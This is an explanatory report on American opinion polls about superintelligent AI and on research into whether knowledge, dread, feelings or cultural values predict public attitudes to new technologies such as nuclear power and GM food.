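# Stories, values and technical knowledge as predictors of public attitudes to superintelligent AI

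## What is superintelligence, and what do people say about it when asked?

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, from scientific research to business, politics and persuasion. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because people are better at almost everything else. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the current term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

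An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of its future. Some AI researchers and company leaders think superintelligence would carry such a risk, since people might be unable to correct or switch off a system that can outthink them. But expecting superintelligence is separate from fearing an existential risk from AI. Someone can expect superintelligence and welcome it, or think it will never come and still fear that a terrorist will use a much weaker AI to design a plague.

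By the autumn of 2026, the subject had become part of ordinary American politics. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe company leaders who want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and a president who opposes one for fear of losing ground to China. Most people have an opinion, but few know how an AI system works. Their opinions might reflect their familiarity with the technology, or the stories, values, group loyalties and feelings they bring to it. Which of these matters depends partly on which opinion a pollster asks about.

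### Worry, likelihood, restriction and priority

Polls about dangerous AI measure four different things, which headlines often conflate: worry (how much a prospect troubles someone), perceived likelihood (how probable they think it is), support for a ban or a slowdown, and priority (where they rank the issue against others, such as prices or health care). Someone can give a high answer on one and a low answer on another without contradicting themselves. Many nervous flyers, for example, worry about a crash they know is very unlikely.

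Survey questions about worry get the highest percentages. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). The question is easy to agree with, because a respondent who thinks the threat is merely possible can honestly choose "somewhat". It also does not mention superintelligence. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity, so many of the 73% may have been thinking of human misuse.

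CNN and the polling firm SSRS asked about something closer to superintelligence, the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence. Of the 1,206 adults they questioned on 16 and 17 September 2026, 88% were concerned and 12% excited, according to 김 (Kim, 2026), in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) words the same result as "more concerned than excited", which is a weaker statement than it looks, because it counts a mildly uneasy person who feels no excitement the same as a very worried one. About three-quarters of the same respondents felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about the rapid growth of AI in general, about 13 points fewer than were concerned about AI surpassing human intelligence.

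In October 2026, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that 33% of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), of many jobs disappearing (65%) and of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%).

Most people do not seem to expect superintelligence soon. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to compare AI with professionals, both now and in ten years, at 15 tasks drawn at random from a list of 22. No task had a majority expecting AI to be better than the professionals in ten years. Translation came highest, at 45%. The figure was 28% for scientific research, 14% for running a business and 13% for complex ethical decisions. These last three were each two or three points above the rating for AI today.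 Events between April and September may have raised these expectations. Still, many Americans seem to dislike the idea of AI surpassing human intelligence without expecting it within ten years.

Support for restricting AI depends heavily on what a pollster proposes to restrict. The clearest recent question on superintelligence comes from the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, hosts an earlier Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults,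 *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). This link to a campaign group is a reason to check the 58% against other surveys, though not to discard it.

In 2023, the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey found that 63% of US adults supported banning smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported banning sentient AI. The drop from 63% to 58% is not evidence that attitudes have softened, because the 58% figure measures opposition to companies building the technology rather than support for a ban, and it comes from registered voters rather than all adults.

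Fewer people choose a complete stop when they can choose a slowdown instead. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public also prefers slowing development to stopping it. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. None of these three questions is about superintelligence, and someone who wants to slow AI down because of job losses gives the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

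*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority for the president in September 2026. This was more than double the share in December, but still far behind the cost of living and jobs.

### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its poll is the best source on how belief that AI will cause human extinction relates to the priority voters give AI, because it measured both in the same people. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, 6% listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% did the first but not the second. By subtraction, about 2% did both, 4% listed AI without saying extinction was likely, and 69% did neither.

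| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| All other answers | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who think AI will probably end humanity put AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures rough, but the belief seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter ranks AI as a leading issue.

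Part of the explanation is that voters can pick only two issues, so someone who picks prices and health care may have AI in third place. Saying that voters "don't care" is therefore too strong. Far more people say AI matters when pollsters let them rate it by itself, because they can call it urgent without giving up another issue. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. In the CNN poll, 64% of registered voters said AI and data centres would be an extremely or very important factor in their vote for Congress.

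How distant the danger seems probably matters too. Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its impact in their own lives, and other polls are consistent with this. In YouGov's April survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot. ABC News found that 57% considered AI bad for society, while 50% considered it good for them personally. "Likely" also doesn't specify a date, so a respondent could sincerely give that answer while imagining extinction in two hundred years, and would then have little reason to vote on it this November.

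Some voters may be very afraid of AI but leave it out of their political choices because no candidate seems likely to help. Boudreau found that many voters trust neither party to handle AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage on it.

Another possibility is that some of the 27% do not hold the belief firmly. Saying "likely" to an interviewer is easy, and many respondents may be considering the question for the first time. A single survey cannot show how many answers are of this kind. The likelihood question measures what people will agree with when someone raises the subject, while the priority question measures what they weigh when choosing between politicians. Studies of where attitudes come from mostly use questions like the likelihood question, so their results apply to beliefs that may have little effect on votes.

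### How much depends on the wording

Small choices in questionnaire design can shift a result by more than most real differences between groups of people. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited, more concerned, or equally excited and concerned. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults this question between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. In September, NBC News (2026) reported that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited.

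At least part of the 18-point gap between those two numbers comes from how the polls asked the question, so it doesn't show that worry rose by that much over one summer. Pew lets people say they have mixed feelings, and more than a third of its respondents do. Any poll that makes those people choose a side will report more worry and more excitement. Worry may still have risen, since warnings about AI were all over the news in September, but these two polls are not enough to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the question.

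The choice of which answers to add together matters as much. Quinnipiac's 73% falls to 38% if only the "very concerned" count. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but people can accept that possibility without thinking it likely or being terrified. In April, YouGov asked people to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned", 31% "curious" and 23% "scared".

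When people choose from a list of risks, the share who pick AI depends partly on what else is on the list. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the leading answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). AI's share on such a question can fall because a war has broken out, even if nobody's view of AI has changed.

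### Attitudes, predictors and causes

An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, which studies in this field measure with surveys. A predictor is any variable that helps to forecast the attitude, such as age, political party, a score on a science quiz or a taste for science fiction. It need not cause the attitude.

A correlation measures how closely two variables move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing one gives no help in guessing the other along a straight line. Squaring the correlation gives R², or variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people's answers that the predictor accounts for. With several predictors, a researcher fits them all at once and calculates

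R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions ÷ squared errors when guessing the average for everyone).

R² ranges from 0, when the predictions are no better than using the average, to 1, when they have no errors. A correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in attitude research, gives an R² of 0.09 and leaves 91% of the variation unexplained.

The table from *The Argument* implies a correlation of about 0.04 between expecting extinction and ranking AI in the top two, for an R² of roughly 0.001. Even with the most generous rounding, R² is only about 0.02. But if every voter who ranked AI in the top two had also expected extinction, the correlation would still be only 0.42 and R² only 0.17, because 6% of voters ranked AI that highly and 27% expected extinction. A low R² can result from the way a question divides people as well as from a weak link between two ideas.

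Self-rated knowledge is how much people say they know about a subject, while tested knowledge is how many factual questions on it they answer correctly. A self-rating partly measures confidence, and confident people may be less afraid of new technology for reasons unrelated to what they know. AI literacy is broader and covers the ability to understand, use and judge AI systems. Researchers usually measure it by self-rating and only sometimes by a test. Use is a separate measure, because people can use a language model without knowing how it works. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

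Suppose a survey finds less worry among people who score high on an AI quiz. Knowledge may have calmed them, or they may have read more about AI because they already liked technology. Or a job in software may have given them both the knowledge and other reasons to worry less, such as a good salary and cheerful colleagues. R² would be the same in all three cases. To find out whether knowledge changes attitudes, a researcher has to change the knowledge, for example by giving a lesson on AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing their answers with the other half's. Such an experiment supports a causal claim only about that lesson and only over the period measured.

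### The rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that people's attitudes to superintelligence depend on how much they know about AI. Its best-known form is the knowledge deficit model, which holds that the public distrusts a technology because it knows too little about it. If so, people who score higher on knowledge tests should worry less than others of the same age, education and politics, and teaching people about the technology should reduce their worry. Another version of the hypothesis predicts the opposite, that people who learn more about AI find more to fear.

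Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so under the opposing hypothesis people have to judge it by something else. They may rely on a story they already know, such as the creation that turns on its maker, or on the feeling that the words "artificial intelligence" evoke. They may also rely on the values of the groups they belong to, or project their own society's motives onto the machine. If this is right, measures of stories, values and feelings should account for most of the variance in attitudes that can be explained, and adding a knowledge test should barely increase R².

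Values and knowledge may also work together. A fact about AI may reassure someone who trusts the companies that build it and alarm someone who does not. If these opposite effects cancel out across the population, a researcher who reports only the overall correlation will wrongly conclude that knowledge has no effect. To test this, a researcher has to check whether the link between knowledge and worry changes with people's values.

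## Did knowing more about earlier technologies make people worry less?

In nearly every country researchers have surveyed, people who know more about science tend to be slightly more favourable to it. The link almost disappears for some controversial technologies, such as genetically modified (GM) food. Nearly all the evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that learning about a technology made anyone less worried. Still, surveys on nuclear power and gene technology go back decades, so they can test the knowledge deficit model over a much longer period than surveys on AI can.

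### Where the knowledge deficit model came from

In the 1980s, many scientists and officials in Europe and North America thought the public was turning against science, and feared that governments would cut research budgets as a result. Surveys from the period found that most people knew few textbook facts, and many concluded that this ignorance explained the suspicion. This explanation is called the "deficit model", a name that *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) notes is somewhat pejorative. Its usual slogan is "to know science is to love it". According to *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008), the model holds that people resist nuclear energy, microwave cooking and genetic science out of ignorance, superstition and fear, and would resist them much less if they understood the science.

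If people oppose a technology because they know little about it, teaching them more should reduce their opposition. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report that called for more science in the media and told scientists they had a duty to communicate with the public. Jane Gregory writes on SciDev.Net that a new Committee on the Public Understanding of Science then set up a book prize, grants and media training for scientists, and that the Economic and Social Research Council ran a research programme on the subject. In 1988, a British survey measured the public's scientific knowledge and attitudes.

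Social scientists soon objected that the deficit model treated people as if they had no relevant knowledge of their own. A farmer may be unable to say what an isotope is but know a lot about how officials handled the last contamination scare, and his memory of it may be why he distrusts a new nuclear plant. By October 2000 the British government had mostly accepted the criticism. The foreword to the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust's *Science and the Public* (2000) calls the deficit model "less relevant today" and looks forward to a model based on engagement. This changed the government's view of how to talk to the public, but left open whether knowledge predicts attitudes.

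### The link in 193 surveys

Allum and colleagues collected the raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys in 40 countries, conducted between 1989 and 2004, and ran the same analysis on each. Most meta-analyses average published results instead, which tends to exaggerate effects because journals prefer studies that find them.

All the surveys tested people's knowledge with four to ten true-or-false questions. Some quizzes covered general textbook science, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and others covered biology and genetics, such as whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes. The attitude questions were about science in general, nuclear power, genetic medicine, GM food or environmental science. They mostly measured approval, though one nuclear question, on how dangerous power stations are, came close to measuring worry.

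The average effect across 499 estimates was 0.08. This is a standardised regression coefficient, which resembles a correlation but adjusts for age, sex and education. Among people who match on all three, those who score one standard deviation higher on the quiz (roughly the gap between an average scorer and someone in the top sixth) have attitudes that are on average 0.08 standard deviations more favourable.

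Squaring the coefficient gives an upper limit on the variance that knowledge explains beyond age, sex and education:

extra R² = 0.08² × (1 − share of the differences in knowledge that age, sex and education predict) ≤ 0.0064.

So adding a science quiz to a survey that already recorded those three things would typically account for less than 1% of the differences in people's attitudes.

The effects varied widely around the average. The variances that Allum and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the effects follow a bell curve, knowledge went with less favourable attitudes in roughly a fifth of cases. Differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of this variation, while about half came from which kind of knowledge a survey tested and which attitude it asked about. The table shows the effect that their full model predicts for each pairing, calculated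 by adding up the model's coefficients. The figures in brackets are upper limits on the extra variance explained.

| Attitude to | General science knowledge | Biology and genetics knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 (1.8%) | 0.09 (0.7%) |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 (1.3%) | no data |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 (4.6%) | 0.12 (1.4%) |
| GM food | 0.03 (0.1%) | 0.07 (0.5%) |
| Environmental science | −0.03 (0.1%) | 0.12 (1.4%) |

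Allum and colleagues emphasise their finding that general science knowledge barely predicts what people think of GM food, while knowledge of genetics predicts it somewhat better. They take this as support for the idea that people draw on knowledge close to the subject when they form an opinion. If so, a quiz about lasers and the Earth's core may measure the wrong knowledge.

The environmental row doesn't fit this explanation well, because knowledge of genetics predicts attitudes to environmental science better than general science knowledge does, which Allum and colleagues call strange. The small negative figure in the same row isn't good evidence that knowledge makes people worry more. One of the example questions is whether modern science will solve environmental problems with little change to our way of life, and a well-informed person could easily disagree without being afraid of any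 technology.

The nuclear row is the closest to this report's question. People who knew more textbook science were slightly more favourable to nuclear power, and the link was about as strong as it was for attitudes to science in general. None of the surveys tested knowledge of reactors or radiation in enough detail to show whether it would predict attitudes better than general textbook knowledge does.

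### Liking science and objecting to a particular use of it

Evans and Durant (1995) surveyed a national sample of more than 2,000 British adults in *The relationship between knowledge and attitudes in the public understanding of science*. People who understood more science were slightly more positive about science in general, but general attitudes were only weakly linked to attitudes to specific areas of research. People who knew more were less supportive of research on human embryos.

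A simple deficit model can't explain this, since it predicts that the same knowledge will reduce opposition everywhere. A plausible explanation is that people object to embryo research on moral grounds. Learning what an embryo is and what researchers do with it doesn't settle whether they should do it, and may make the moral question more vivid to someone who had never thought about it.

Evans and Durant also found that well-informed people gave more consistent answers across different questions. Knowledge may therefore help people work out what they think without moving everyone's attitudes in the same direction. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Martin and Tait in which a high level of knowledge about agricultural biotechnology was associated with both very positive and very negative attitudes. Such opposite effects could cancel out in an overall correlation.

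Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, used survey data to test whether the link between scientific knowledge and attitudes to science depends on what people know about politics and institutions. Critics of the deficit model had argued that people judge science by their understanding of its political, economic and regulatory setting, but had relied mostly on case studies. Sturgis and Allum concluded that scientific knowledge clearly mattered, but that the simple deficit model was wrong about how it worked.

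The two kinds of knowledge could interact. Learning how a vaccine trial works may reassure someone who knows that an independent regulator checks the results, but do little for someone who has never heard of the regulator. Sturgis and Allum call knowledge a "determinant" of attitudes, a stronger word than a survey can justify.

### Knowing and thinking you know

Most of these surveys tested people's knowledge with a quiz. Asking people to rate their own knowledge can produce a very different result, and GM food is the best-known example.

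*Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) reports a December 2017 survey of 501 American adults, who rated how concerned they were about GM food and how strongly they opposed it, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The two answers were so closely correlated (0.88) that the researchers averaged them. Participants then rated their own understanding of GM food from 1 to 7 and answered 15 true-or-false science questions, five of them on genetics. They could say how sure they were of each answer, so scores ran from −45 to 45.

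The strongest opponents scored lowest on the quiz and rated their own understanding highest. Compared with people who had no opposition, extreme opponents are predicted to score about 8 points lower on the quiz and rate themselves about 1.6 points higher. The reported statistics imply correlations with opposition of about −0.21 for tested knowledge and 0.29 for self-rated knowledge, or R² values of 0.04 and 0.09. Self-ratings therefore explained about twice as much of the variation in opposition as quiz scores did.

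Fernbach and colleagues checked several other explanations. The pattern remained when a new sample rated their knowledge first, which suggests that people weren't just exaggerating their knowledge to justify strong opposition they had already declared. The quiz also seems relevant to most opponents' concerns, since 73% of those asked gave food safety or health, rather than environmental or social effects, as their main reason for opposing GM crops. The pattern also appeared for gene therapy, which people opposed much less, and it held when the researchers controlled for education.

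The pattern was less consistent abroad. In France and Germany, stronger opponents rated their knowledge higher, but their quiz scores were not significantly lower. Fernbach and colleagues think the quiz result was a false negative, because in an older European survey stronger opponents scored lower in 20 of 25 countries, including France and Germany.

Fernbach and colleagues questioned another 499 Americans about climate change. Neither kind of knowledge significantly predicted how far people's views were from the scientific consensus. The researchers suspect that people follow their group on such a politicised subject, whatever they know. Light later led a study of eight subjects, including nuclear power and vaccination. According to Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, the pattern was fairly general but did not appear for climate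 change, evolution or the big bang.

Other researchers have found a similar gap between confidence and knowledge but disagree about who has it. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) point out that the GM food scale started at "no opposition", so it grouped neutral people with enthusiasts. They surveyed 2,051 British adults using a scale that separated the two. It asked whether people in charge of new developments in genetic science could be trusted and whether others exaggerated its benefits. Strong supporters and strong critics both rated their understanding higher than people in the middle did, but only the supporters' quiz scores matched their confidence.

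This changes the interpretation of the GM food result. People may need to feel well informed before they take a strong position on either side, and the opponents happen to be the ones who are mistaken. Overconfidence may therefore not push people towards opposition in particular. A straight line misses much of this pattern. On the question about trust, people's positions accounted for 2.5% of the variance in self-rated understanding when Fonseca and colleagues fitted a line, and 6.6% when they fitted a curve. The most critical group had only 47 people, but the curve remained when the researchers drew equal numbers from every group.

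*A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2019) challenges the phrase "know the least", because it found that negative attitudes peaked among people with middling knowledge scores, who also gave the most wrong answers. It analysed 84,469 interviews from 34 countries, conducted between 1989 and 2005. It used wrong answers rather than self-ratings as a sign of confidence, since anyone unsure could have said "don't know". The 2023 journal version, *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes*, reports the same pattern in four large surveys from Europe and the United States.

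I would not put much weight on the exact location of that peak. Someone who guesses on every true-or-false question will get about half of them right and so appear to have intermediate knowledge and high confidence, while someone equally ignorant who always answers "don't know" will score zero. People who are willing to guess may also be more willing to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, including negative ones about science. Some people could therefore be in the middle group because of how they answer surveys rather than how much they know.

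Feeling well informed does not always go with opposition either. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who rated their own knowledge higher were more likely to agree that GM food is safe, the reverse of what Fernbach and colleagues' result would suggest. *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle* reported a pattern closer to theirs, with about 21% of the most confident participants extremely negative, compared with 10–14% of the less confident. The difference may come from the questions or the samples. Because the direction of the link between self-rated knowledge and attitudes varies even for one technology, studies of AI literacy that rely on self-ratings call for caution.

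### How good a case the model still has

The best argument for the deficit model is that studies keep finding a link between scientific knowledge and favourable attitudes to science. Sturgis and colleagues tested it on the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries, most of which earlier studies had left out. People with more scientific knowledge had more favourable attitudes to science in every country except Morocco. In the 124 countries with enough data, the standardised effect after controlling for income, education and other characteristics was 0.158, close to the 0.14 that Allum and colleagues had found for science in general. Squaring 0.158 shows that knowledge explained at most 2.5% of the variance in attitudes.

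The survey's knowledge measure was very crude. It combined three questions: whether studying diseases is part of science, whether the respondent had understood a definition of science the interviewer had just read out, and whether they had ever heard of a vaccine. Only the first resembles a quiz question much. The attitude questions were about whether science benefits people, so a respondent could give the most favourable answers and still be very afraid of a particular technology.

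Sturgis and colleagues argue that a crude measure makes the real link look weaker than it is, and there is a standard formula for this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the quiz × reliability of the attitude scale),

where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of noise. Suppose both reliabilities were 0.6, a made-up but unexceptional figure for short scales. An observed correlation of 0.14 would then mean a true one of about 0.23, and the variance explained would rise from 2% to about 5%. This is a real improvement for the model, but it still leaves about 95% of the differences between people to something else. The formula also can't correct for a quiz that reliably measures the wrong thing, such as lasers when the subject is GM food.

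Some published figures make knowledge look like a much stronger predictor because they describe groups rather than individuals. Francisco and colleagues report R² values as high as 0.99 for the link between quiz scores and agreement with certain statements about science. They grouped people by quiz score, calculated the proportion of each group that agreed, and fitted a line through the proportions. This averaging removes nearly all the disagreement between people with the same score, which is most of what a theory of attitudes has to explain.

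Knowledge can compare well with other predictors even when it explains little of the variation in attitudes. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres compared it with political ideology and thinking style across various controversial subjects, and found that basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs. A consistent predictor can still be weak, and on some subjects knowledge goes with wider disagreement between political groups. But anyone who dismisses knowledge because it explains 2% of the variance should apply the same standard to values and feelings.

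The model is weakest on causation. Its supporters ran campaigns because they expected teaching to change attitudes, but a correlation can't show that it does. Sturgis and colleagues accept that people who like science may learn more about it as a result, and they describe the support from experiments that gave people information as mixed at best. Fernbach and colleagues see little evidence that education meaningfully changes attitudes to GM food, and note that it sometimes backfires. They suggest that people may first have to notice the gaps in their knowledge, because someone who already feels well informed has little reason to listen.

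The model is also hard to apply to any technology whose safety is in dispute. Fernbach and colleagues cite a poll in which 88% of scientists, but only 37% of the public, thought GM food was safe to eat. A gap that large makes it at least reasonable to ask what the scientists know that the public doesn't. Where experts are divided, more knowledge could just as well make someone more worried.

Failed information campaigns are only weak evidence against the model, since a leaflet teaches very little and years of science lessons might still change attitudes. In the Wellcome data, people who had learned about science at secondary school were somewhat more favourable to it than people who hadn't, even after controls for their knowledge scores, income and general level of education. But the lessons weren't randomly assigned, and people who had the chance to study science may differ from those who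 didn't in ways the survey didn't record.

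## What besides knowledge shapes worry about a new technology?

Scores on science quizzes explain at most a few per cent of the differences in people's attitudes to earlier technologies. Since the 1970s, psychologists have looked for better explanations in the qualities of a danger, the feeling it evokes and the values of the groups people belong to. The qualities of a danger mostly explain why people fear one technology more than another, while values help explain why two people disagree about the same technology.

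### Dread and unfamiliarity

Many engineers in the 1970s couldn't understand why people accepted cars and cigarettes but fought nuclear power, which killed far fewer people. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on this question in his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic group) and college students ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Both groups put nuclear power first, while risk experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths from each one, but the other two groups' rankings did not.

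To find out what the public was judging instead, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on a list of qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether an accident could kill many people at once and whether science understands the danger. They averaged the ratings across people and looked at which qualities rose and fell together. Hazards that people considered uncontrollable tended to be the ones they also considered catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk. One score can therefore stand in for all of these qualities, and Slovic called it dread. Newness, invisibility, delayed harm and poor scientific understanding formed a separate cluster, which amounts to unfamiliarity. The statistical method, factor analysis, finds the scores that make this approximation as close as possible:

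average rating of a hazard on a quality ≈ a × (the hazard's dread) + b × (the hazard's unfamiliarity).

Each quality has its own weights, a and b, which are the same for every hazard. For "catastrophic", a is large and b is small, while for "new", a is small and b is large. The 1987 article maps 81 hazards that people had rated on 18 qualities, so the method condenses 1,458 average ratings into 162 scores, two for each hazard. Some of the hazards fall roughly as follows.

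| | Low dread | High dread |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Microwave ovens, water fluoridation | Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste |
| Familiar | Bicycles, home swimming pools | Handguns, commercial aviation |

Dread affects worry about a technology more than unfamiliarity does. The more people dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people dreaded them much less and saw them as more voluntary and familiar.

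This report places superintelligence on the map by reasoning, not measurement. A machine that nobody could switch off would be uncontrollable by definition, and if it caused an existential catastrophe, the harm would be fatal, global and involuntary. It would also be new, and its dangers might stay invisible until it was too late. This puts it in the same corner as a reactor accident, and probably further out. But a respondent who imagines superintelligence as a better version of the chatbot on her phone may see it as familiar and voluntary, and so place it much closer to the microwave oven. Experts usually judge a technology's risk by its annual deaths, and no such figure exists for superintelligence.

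The main weakness of this approach is that it averages away the differences between people. In the study of 30 hazards, ratings of dread and lethality predicted the two lay groups' average risk judgments almost perfectly, but predicting averages has the same problem as the very high R² values that Francisco and colleagues obtained by grouping people by quiz score. If everybody agreed that superintelligence is more dreadful than a bicycle, dread would explain why average worry about superintelligence is high, but not why one person worries more than her neighbour. The approach also risks circularity, since someone who says she dreads a hazard has come close to saying that she is worried about it.

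### Judging by feeling

Risk and benefit are different things, and if they go together at all in the real world, the link should be positive. Societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless, so most of the dangerous activities that remain have some benefit. Yet people who consider a technology risky usually also consider it less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that both judgments come from the same feeling. Someone asked how risky pesticides are consults her overall like or dislike of pesticides, which is easier than weighing evidence, and does the same when asked how beneficial they are. In a simple form:

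risk rating = −p × feeling + other reasons

benefit rating = q × feeling + other reasons

Here p and q measure how heavily she relies on the feeling. If the other reasons are unrelated, the two ratings move in opposite directions whenever p and q are both above zero, and the link gets stronger as either grows.

The inverse link between perceived risk and benefit could come from feeling, but people might also calmly weigh the good against the bad and report their net judgment whichever question they hear. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that hurrying people would leave them less time for this weighing and make them depend more on feeling. They asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants, and gave about half the students only 5.2 seconds per rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit for an item was −0.37 among the hurried students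 and −0.12 among the others, and it was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. When the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference that fell just short of significance even on a lenient test.

Their other experiment is more persuasive because it changed what people knew. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text on each that covered only its risks or only its benefits, and rated both again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and its federal inspectors. Its readers' average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't discuss benefits. Someone who judged risks and benefits separately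 would have had little reason to change the benefit rating, but if both ratings depend on one feeling about nuclear power, a text that improves that feeling should change both.

The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of trials, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

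*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. The table shows how much people changed the rating their text did not address.

| Subject of the text | Rating not addressed | Predicted change | Average change on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
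| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Reading about a technology's benefits lowers the risk people perceive by a little over half a point immediately afterwards, but reading that the benefits are small does not raise it. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about low benefits may not arouse much feeling, or that people sense that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

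Their main criticism is that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feeling caused the changes. The replication recorded people's general mood, but not how the texts made them feel about nuclear power. The inverse link was somewhat stronger among those in a pleasant mood. Some readers may instead have made a sensible inference, for example that if the government pays inspectors to work at every nuclear plant, it presumably thinks the plants are worth having. Others may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

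The experiments are also evidence against treating knowledge and feeling as competing explanations. Each text consisted mostly of factual claims, so information did change how risky people thought a technology was, as the deficit model would predict. But it also changed their views on a question it didn't answer. A person who hears only that superintelligence could cure diseases might similarly come to think it less likely to escape human control, though neither experiment tested this.

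### Fitting beliefs to a group's values

Cultural cognition is the theory that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. It grew out of the anthropologist Mary Douglas's work. Researchers measure these values on two scales. The hierarchy-egalitarianism scale measures how far people accept differences of rank and wealth, and the individualism-communitarianism scale measures whether they think people should look after themselves or society should look after everyone. A typical individualist survey statement is "The government should stop telling people how to live their lives."

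The theory proposes that people's beliefs about a danger are influenced by what the danger would justify. If a factory's emissions are dangerous, the government has a reason to restrict it. An individualist who dislikes restrictions on business finds the danger easier to doubt, and an egalitarian who blames industry for inequality finds it easier to believe. Neither needs to be aware of this influence. The theory doesn't predict that one group is more fearful in general. For example, people with hierarchical and communitarian values tend to see more danger in abortion.

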